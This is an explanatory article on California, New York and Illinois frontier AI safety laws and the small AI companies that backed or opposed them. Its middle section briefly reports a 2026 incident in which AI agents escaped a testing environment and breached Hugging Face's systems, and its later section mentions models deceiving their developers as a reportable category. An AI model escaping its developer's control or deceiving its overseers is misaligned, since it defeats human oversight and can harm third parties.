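# Startup founders and small AI companies who supported frontier AI safety bills

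## Frontier AI safety bills and the small companies around them

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law that would give developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models duties meant to prevent catastrophes. In the United States, only states have enacted such bills. California's SB 1047, from 2024, was the first to pass a state legislature, and much of the argument over it concerned companies far too small to train such models. Y Combinator, which funds and coaches very young startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill would hurt startups and that startups opposed it. Some startups nevertheless backed it in writing, and more founders and small companies supported later state bills. It is hard to tell how typical either group was, partly because startups differ widely in how these laws would affect them.

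### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

Frontier models are the largest AI models of their day. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes them as large, general-purpose systems trained on vast datasets and reused across many applications. One model can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question, and thousands of companies that had no part in training it can build products on it.

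Legislators need a test that developers can apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. They have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second about three years.

The harms in question are extreme ones. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, starts from a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to take one of three forms:

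- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or its user.

The exclusions cover information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

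The bills leave out most of what people complain about in AI, such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and lost jobs. Other laws deal with those, and some apply to much smaller companies. A founder who calls "AI regulation" a burden may well be thinking of one of those laws.

Testimony and a later incident bear on how realistic the extreme harms are. When Illinois took up a frontier bill, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants more AI regulation, testified that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) mentions a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging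 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not meet the statutory definition of a catastrophe, but it involved software acting outside its developer's control, which is the third form on New York's list. The victim was itself an AI company, much smaller than the leading developers.

### The bills from 2024 to 2026

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over certain grave harms. The California Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Legislators had amended it eight times by early July, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and they amended it again in August. The dates of letters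 for and against the bill therefore matter, because a startup that objected in June was responding to a different text from one that wrote in support in late August.

The legislature gave the bill final approval at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to regulate, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A law based on that reasoning would regulate more small companies.

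Newsom also asked a group of academics and other experts what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led the group. Their 2025 report recommended an approach the three called "trust but verify," in which the state would require developers to disclose how they handle risk and would base further rules on the resulting evidence.

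SB 53, also by Wiener, followed that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) lists the law's main parts. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whistleblowers get legal protection, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. It drops SB 1047's shutdown duty and liability provisions. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its practical effect is not yet clear. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, argues that California's choices in implementing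 the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses on 12 June 2025 but reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with wording from the California law. Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), on the understanding that amendments would follow.

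Hochul signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They brought the act close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and funds a dedicated oversight office by charging large developers.

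The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code on the New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* (2026) page. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that a registration portal opened in November 2026, and some coverage that month wrongly described the law as already in effect.

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial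 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Startup coalitions took part in the debate over SB 315, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, which both testified for it. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). If that is close to right, few developers of frontier models could stay out of all three.

At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second New York bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would go further. It would add state-licensed examiners and quarterly reports on how far a developer has automated its own AI research. It would also let a state office limit the computing power a developer uses where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

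### The federal attempt to override state laws

Congress could still preempt these state laws by passing a federal statute that displaces them. Many in the technology industry have asked it to do so, but it had not as of the end of November 2026.

Instead, there was a year of executive action, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules may implicitly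 displace a law like Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has answered each time that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. No court had settled the question by late November. Colorado rewrote its act before any judge ruled on the lawsuits against it, so pressure can change a state law without a federal statute.

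Proposals in Congress have moved quickly, but none has come close to enactment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have suspended state laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block releases. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer and that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

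The leading House bill is now the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the same areas that the California, New York and Illinois laws regulate. On 19 November, however, Trahan called for a version that sets only a federal floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a floor more likely.

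Small companies have an interest in replacing fifty state rulebooks with one, but the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers and users of AI. If it passed in that form, the largest developers would get relief from state frontier laws, while a twenty-person company selling a hiring tool would face the same state rules for deployers as before. Founders' views may not reflect this distinction. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026 were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

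### Four kinds of small AI company

A frontier bill's effect on a firm depends more on what the firm does with models than on its headcount or age. Small AI companies fall into four rough groups on that basis.

**Application companies** build products on models that other companies train. These laws do not bind them but can affect them indirectly. A supplier could pass on its compliance costs or delay a release. Under RAISE Act 2.0, the state could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, which would be serious for a company whose product depends on that model. Application companies would also learn more about the models they buy, since developers must publish each model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

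Brookings expects safety paperwork to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so that startups adopt it even when the law doesn't require it. Some venture investors worry about what this will cost the companies they fund, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet reliably estimated the costs.

**Companies that fine-tune or release open-weight models** are closer to being covered by these bills. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most small firms in this group start from a model that a much larger company has released for free, so they are most exposed to that company's decisions. Nobody can recall weights after release, so a law that holds developers responsible for what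 strangers later do with a model gives developers much more reason to stop publishing than one that mainly requires disclosure. New York counts fine-tuning toward its computing threshold, so it also matters whether a firm must count computing that another company used on the same model. These firms could gain a clear statement that ordinary fine-tuning lies outside the law, along with some protection from the kind of break-in that Hugging Face suffered.

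**Young labs that hope to train frontier models** are the only group here that plans to become a covered developer. The laws would impose costs on them later, and how heavy those costs are depends on when they begin. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act keep their fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which gives a newcomer time to grow. Critics quoted by Brookings say such an abrupt threshold tempts companies to stay just under it or restructure to avoid it. Yet a young lab could also benefit, because much of SB 53 codifies what the biggest developers already said they were doing, so a rival can no longer gain an edge by quietly dropping its safety work. A public computing cluster, if California ever builds one, would also be worth more to a lab that cannot afford its own.

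**Companies that sell AI testing or safety tools** have the most obvious reason to support these bills, which create customers for them. California and New York make large developers explain how they use outside evaluators. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, and RAISE Act 2.0 would require examiners with a state licence. Such laws could also improve evaluators' access to company information. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited company information. Licensing rules could end up favouring large accounting and consulting firms over small testing firms. Still, small testing firms have a commercial interest in frontier bills, so their support is weak evidence of what other startups think, even if they are right on the merits.

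Trade associations rarely report how many of their members train, modify or test AI models, or use AI at all. In a letter raising concerns about SB 315 and other Illinois AI bills, the Consumer Technology Association described 80% of its more than 1,200 members as small businesses and early-stage companies. That figure does not show how many of them do any of these things.

Notion, which makes software for notes, documents and shared projects, says it has over 100 million users, and few people would call it a small business. Under a frontier bill, though, it is an application company in much the same position as a five-person startup that buys access to the same models. Even revenue above $500 million would not change this, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Notion's size does give it more bargaining power with suppliers and more money to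 pay lawyers, so its comfort with a bill does not show that a tiny firm would be comfortable too.

The opposite case is a lab that has raised billions of dollars, employs a few dozen people and sells almost nothing. It looks like a startup by headcount, age and revenue, and under SB 53's revenue threshold it counts as a smaller developer, with lighter duties. But it may be training models as powerful as anyone's. RAISE Act 2.0 is partly a response to this problem. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, a test aimed at well-funded companies with no public product. The same lab could then count as a smaller developer in California and a covered developer in New York.

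## Which small AI companies the bills would have bound

SB 1047 would have placed developer duties on a small company only if it used more than $100 million worth of computing to train one model, or more than $10 million worth to fine-tune another company's model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no spending test, so they can apply to a lab with a smaller budget, but they require much less of such a lab. All three can also affect companies that have no duties under them, by changing the price, quality and availability of the models those companies buy or download. Much of the 2024 argument about startups was about these indirect effects, although both sides often framed it as a dispute over which companies would be covered.

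### SB 1047's tests and duties

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed would have placed duties on the developer of a "covered model," meaning one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing that cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a lab that owned its chips could not have claimed a lower figure. Spending on salaries, data and computing for the lab's other models would not have counted.

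A company could also have become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and that computing cost the company more than $10 million. From January 2027 a state agency could have changed both computing thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

Before training began, a company that met either test would have needed protections against theft and misuse of the model, the ability to shut it down, and a written protocol for testing whether it could cause critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The company would have had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical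 harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be slightly more than $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

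Operators of very large computing clusters would have had separate duties to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The definition covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A small cloud company renting out a few thousand chips would have been well below that threshold.

### What changed between June and August 2024

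LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions of SB 1047 dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The rule on fine-tuning changed most. An earlier draft set the fine-tuning threshold relative to the computing used on the original model, and the commentator thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, read it as a quarter of that amount. A small company therefore depended on the original developer to disclose the total. By July, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill had a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP but no dollar threshold.

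Some of the June changes made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* includes amendments that removed an exemption for models a developer could show to be low-risk and added yearly audits starting in 2028, a date legislators later moved up to 2026. The amendments also let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, redefine covered models starting in 2027.

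The August changes mostly went the other way. Senator Wiener announced them on 15 August, and they appeared in print on 19 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, summarised them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill:

- Nobody who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would count as a developer, and no agency could change that figure.
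- A developer would owe "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, where earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
- Developers would record their specific tests before releasing a model, where earlier drafts had required them to specify the tests before training it.
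- The Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications both disappeared.

The two fullest statements of the startup case against the bill came just before this, and both criticised the July text. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, and Engine (2024), a nonprofit that advocates for startups, wrote on 6 August.

### The two tiers of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

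In July 2025, SB 53 applied in full to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever their income. The Assembly privacy committee then proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups, according to its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Under that version, a lab with little revenue would have had no obligations. Amendments on 5 September raised the threshold to $500 million but covered smaller labs again, with lighter requirements.

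The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lays out the result. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP has to do the following, even with no revenue at all:

- Publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model. It gives the developer's website and a way to make contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A model card, the technical summary that labs usually publish anyway, is enough if it contains these items.
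- Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers only, but the committee's analysis and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* say it applies to all frontier developers. In practice, a young lab might never file a report, because most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

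Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue, must also produce the safety framework, publish the risk summaries, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to these large developers. A small lab that skipped its transparency report would be breaking the law but would not face that fine.

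The RAISE Act as finally enacted uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. All frontier developers must produce the short report. They must also report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, a demanding deadline for a lab without a compliance team. Only large developers must file a disclosure statement and face the act's penalties for reporting failures, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

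The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Gluck, and it had no lighter tier. It also treated some smaller models as frontier models if their developers had spent more than $5 million on computing to train them by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A startup that distilled one such model for $6 million would still have been exempt, because its total spending was far below $100 million. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Governor Hochul wanted changes because the bill imposed broad duties without enough specificity. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final act replaced the training-cost test with California's definitions.

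Under both laws, a company that adapts someone else's frontier model probably does not have to count the original training toward the 10^26 total. The laws define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use," which most naturally means the company's own. On that reading, a firm that adds a small amount of training to a large open-weight model would not become a frontier developer.

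### What 10^26 operations cost

A leading chip in 2024 could plausibly perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second in a real training run and rent for $2 an hour. At those rates, a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost about $139 million. With 10,000 chips, it would take more than nine months.

Rental prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and the month, so it helps to see how far the answer moves:

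| Useful operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 3×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^14 | $3 | $208 million | $63 million |
| 4×10^14 | $2 | $139 million | $42 million |
| 4×10^14 | $1 | $69 million | $21 million |
| 10^15 (a faster chip) | $4 | $111 million | $33 million |

At the slower speed, 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million once a chip-hour costs less than $1.44. Below that price, SB 1047 would have stopped applying to a model just over the computing threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no cost test, so cheaper computing brings more small labs into their lower tier. If the price halved twice, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $35 million, which many venture-backed companies could raise.

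The last column shows that, at any of these prices, a company would spend $10 million on fine-tuning long before it reached 3×10^25 FLOP, and it had to pass both thresholds to be covered. The new $10 million rule therefore exempted hardly anyone whom the computing threshold had not already exempted. It served mainly as insurance, because an agency could have lowered the computing threshold after 2027 but not the dollar threshold.

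### Four imagined firms

The table applies SB 1047 as passed, SB 53 as signed and the RAISE Act as amended to one hypothetical company of each kind, assuming the $2 price.

| Firm | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company: 12 staff, buys access to a frontier model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Fine-tuning company: spends $200,000 adapting an open-weight frontier model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
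| Young lab: $30 million in revenue, trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP for about $167 million | Every developer duty, including shutdown capability and yearly audits | Short report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Short report, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Testing firm: 20 staff, audits other companies' models | State rules for auditors, with penalties for knowing misrepresentation | No duties | No duties |

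The fine-tuning company's $200,000 buys about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, roughly one two-hundredth of what SB 1047 required. To become a developer under that bill, it would have had to spend about $50 million on fine-tuning. Even then, it would have no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because it would have used only 3.6×10^25 FLOP of its own.

Whether the young lab would have been covered depends on how much compute its training run used. If it had used 8×10^25 FLOP at a cost of $111 million, none of the three laws would apply, even though this exceeds $100 million. If it had used 1.2×10^26 FLOP, it would have had the same duties as Google under SB 1047. Labs like this are the only small companies for which the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 made a large direct difference.

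SB 1047 would have both created a market for the testing firm's audits and regulated its work. SB 53 does neither, because legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 before passing the bill. They also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a danger has less legal protection than an employee who does.

### The argument that startups would pay anyway

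Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies at the time, and Engine argued that a bill aimed at the largest labs would still hurt startups. Their argument has four premises, and a reader can accept some without the others. Wiener had already answered many of these points in a 1 July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, and he returned to them on 11 August in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, another critic of the bill.

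Opponents said the thresholds would soon catch startups. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over that amount for the purpose. But money raised for training can also pay for data and for several models, and only the computing for a single model counted toward the bill's threshold. The firm also listed three models that already exceeded 3×10^25 FLOP (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4). That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model already over 10^26 FLOP, so it covered none of the three. The law firm Orrick (2024) wrote in July that no publicly disclosed model passed the main threshold.

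Engine argued that protection for startups could weaken over time because computing would get cheaper and regulators might move the threshold in either direction. Under SB 1047, cheaper computing would have strengthened that protection, as the $1.44 example shows. The concern about regulators is fairer, but the $100 million floor limited what they could do.

Startups were more likely to cross the threshold by spending more on training. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. A young lab that kept pace would eventually have had the same obligations as Google, but with a few outside lawyers instead of a legal department. Senator Wiener wrote in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that models costing over $100 million come only from "large labs, not startups." That was true of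 nearly all startups, but it left out the heavily funded exceptions by treating them as large labs.

Modifying a covered model did not by itself make a company a developer under the bill, at least in the final text. Andreessen Horowitz argued that anyone who changed a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill had no cost threshold for modified copies. This confused the definition of a developer with that of a "derivative," the bill's term for a modified copy. Derivatives mattered because the original developer had to consider the harm they might do. Wiener had written on 1 July that nobody would have obligations without a massive amount of fine-tuning, but a founder reading the July version still had some reason for doubt. The August amendments addressed that doubt with the $10 million figure and a clarification that a company had to reach the threshold through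 its own fine-tuning.

On liability, Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law, and that SB 1047 would let only the state sue. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely economic loss. That objection has little bearing on the harms in the bill, which were mostly deaths and damage suffered by people who had signed no contract. But Wiener also described the July text as narrower than it was. He wrote that the state could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure, whereas Calvin's summary lists the limit on penalties without harm among the changes made in August.

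The premise about open-weight models is the strongest of the four. Engine explained that startups value these models because someone else has already paid for the expensive part of training. If the bill discouraged large companies from releasing them, startups would suffer even if they never came near a threshold. Much of the public argument was about the shutdown duty, which nobody can carry out on copies that other people have downloaded. Andreessen Horowitz read the July text as applying this duty to models outside the developer's control. Wiener denied this, and his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) repeats that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The final text refers to models "controlled by a developer," which supports his reading.

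Besides the shutdown duty, developers had another reason to hesitate over a release. The bill required them to test whether other people's modifications could make their models dangerous, and it counted removing the safeguards as a modification. Safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from one that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, another sponsor, Gandhi said that responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner once it spent more than $10 million, which implies that it would stay with the original developer below that figure. The rule that protected small fine-tuning companies thus left more of the risk with the large companies whose models they used. The August text softened this by limiting responsibility to harm that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled.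 The bill never took effect, so the number of releases it would have prevented is unknown.

The bill might also have affected startups through the companies that supplied their models. Andreessen Horowitz warned that a startup could suddenly lose access to a model if the attorney general had it shut down. Engine thought the bill would discourage companies from developing models, and that startups would then face higher prices and poorer quality because fewer suppliers were competing. Wiener mainly answered that the large labs had already promised to do this testing, so the bill would add little to their costs. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, although a court could still have issued an injunction.

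Neither side estimated the cost to customers. If a hypothetical supplier with $5 billion in annual revenue spent $50 million a year on compliance and passed on all of it, prices would rise by 1%, and a startup that spends $200,000 a year on model access would pay $2,000 more. Losing a supplier, or an open-weight model it had built its product on, could cost the same startup far more. The argument that the bills would hurt startups indirectly is therefore stronger when it is about availability rather than price. It is much weaker against SB 53, which neither requires shutdown capability nor prohibits the release of a risky model.

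### The complaint that SB 53 exempted small developers

A year later, business groups objected that SB 53 focused on large developers and left out small ones whose models might be just as dangerous, which was in tension with the objection about startups. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, made this complaint in a joint letter that the committee's September analysis quotes at length. Their example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled those of the leading American labs even though it had far fewer resources.

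These groups did not write the August 2024 letters, and they said they had taken the same view of SB 1047. The wider industry's argument did reverse. In 2024 legislators heard that a frontier bill would burden small companies, and in 2025 they heard that one burdened too few of them. Someone could consistently hold both views if they wanted rules based on what a model can do, which is roughly what the groups asked for. But such rules could place more duties on a startup with a capable model than a revenue test would.

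Newsom's veto message had made a point similar to the groups' about small models. His expert group also advised against thresholds based on a company's size, because small entities can build influential and risky models and because a revenue test can catch a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Anthropic, by contrast, backed SB 53 partly because it spared smaller companies, which it considered less likely to build powerful models.

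DeepSeek was a poor example for the change the groups wanted because it illustrates a problem with the computing threshold, not the revenue test. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26 FLOP, so SB 53 would have missed them even without a revenue test. They added that government testing had found those models much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The letter also described the bill as if it applied only to developers with $500 million in revenue, although the September amendments had just given smaller frontier developers duties of their own.

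The computing threshold will become a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, in four years a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model with an eighth of the computing, which would cost about $17 million at the prices used above. A startup could afford that and would have no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, while a less efficient lab that used the full 10^26 FLOP would still have to report.

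Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, and it may propose criteria based on what models can do. Only the legislature can adopt any changes. The law's first year offers little public evidence to guide these decisions, because the state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until the same date. Those summaries will combine and anonymise the reports, so they may not show whether any came from a small lab. New York's first report is due in 2028.

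## The startups that backed SB 1047 and their arguments

Three well-funded startups, Notion, Imbue and Magic, backed SB 1047 in 2024, as did a handful of smaller AI companies. Notion builds its product on other companies' models, so the bill would have imposed no duties on it. It argued that a startup might gain from rules on its suppliers. Imbue and Magic trained their own models and might one day have had to comply. More founders publicly opposed the bill than supported it, and over 130 signed a letter against it with Y Combinator, according to Local News Matters.

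### What counts as support

Lists of supporters mix several kinds of evidence, which commit a company to very different things. None of them binds it legally.

A company letter is the strongest evidence that a startup backed SB 1047. An officer signs it on the company's behalf and gives reasons that others can check, and the company would embarrass itself by later lobbying against the bill. But the letter shows support only for the version its author had read, and SB 1047 changed often.

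California's legislative committees list the registered supporters and opponents of a bill at the end of each bill analysis. The list doesn't include their reasons or the names of the people who signed for them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted a statement from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities," so some of the small companies on its list probably just added their names to a shared text.

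A founder's personal statement commits only the founder, not the company. The difference hardly matters at a five-person company, but it does at one with a board and outside investors. An employee's signature does not commit the employer and may contradict the employer's position.

The best-known supporters were not small companies. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called the bill a "tough call" but thought California should probably pass it (Fortune, 2024). Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* attributes many of the August amendments to Anthropic. Anthropic then cautiously supported the bill but still worried about a state agency's power over auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). About 120 current and former employees of leading labs signed a statement supporting the bill in September, according to Axios'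 *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), although OpenAI opposed it.

### The companies on record

The table lists the main small and mid-sized companies, with the kind of support each gave and the bill text current at the time.

| Company | Business in 2024 | Evidence of support | Text at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion | Notes and documents, with AI features built on other companies' models | Letter signed by a cofounder, 16 August | 3 July text; August changes announced but not yet in print |
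| Imbue | Its own models for AI agents | Registered position, April; sponsors' list, September | 20 March text; final text |
| Magic | Its own models for writing software | Sponsors' list, September | Final text |
| Elicit | A research assistant for scientific papers | Registered positions, April and June | 20 March and 5 June texts |
| Depict.ai | Product displays and recommendations for online shops | Registered positions, April and June | 20 March and 5 June texts |
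| Gladstone AI | Advice on AI risk, mainly for governments | Registered positions, April and June | 20 March and 5 June texts |

Notion, a San Francisco company, raised money in 2021 at a $10 billion valuation from investors including Sequoia and Coatue. Simon Last, a cofounder, signed the letter from Notion (2024) to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Senator Wiener had announced his major August amendments the day before, but Last still defended the older requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Notion therefore endorsed a stricter bill than the one that reached the governor. The company has since added AI agents that carry out tasks across a customer's documents, which makes it more dependent on its suppliers' models than it was in 2024.

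Imbue, one of the few SB 1047 supporters that might have become a covered developer, announced in 2023 that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of over $1 billion. Its investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, the science philanthropy Astera Institute, and Simon Last of Notion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Imbue as a supporter for a hearing on 2 April 2024. Imbue later moved away from training large models and became something close to an application company. By 2025 its main product was Sculptor, a program for running several coding agents at once that relied on Anthropic's Claude Code.

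Imbue probably didn't change its mind about the bill, although it is missing from the Assembly committee's list in June. The Iron Workers' union and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, disappeared from the list at the same time, and the committee may not have received their letters. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, again lists both Imbue and the Iron Workers as supporters.

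Magic is on the same list of supporters. It had about two dozen employees and announced in August 2024, as the legislature was finishing work on the bill, that it had raised another $320 million, for a total of $465 million. Its investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company. The sponsors didn't quote anyone at Magic or give its reasons for supporting the bill. Their list is weaker evidence than Notion's letter because they had an interest in making it long, though a company with that much money could easily have objected if they had listed it wrongly.

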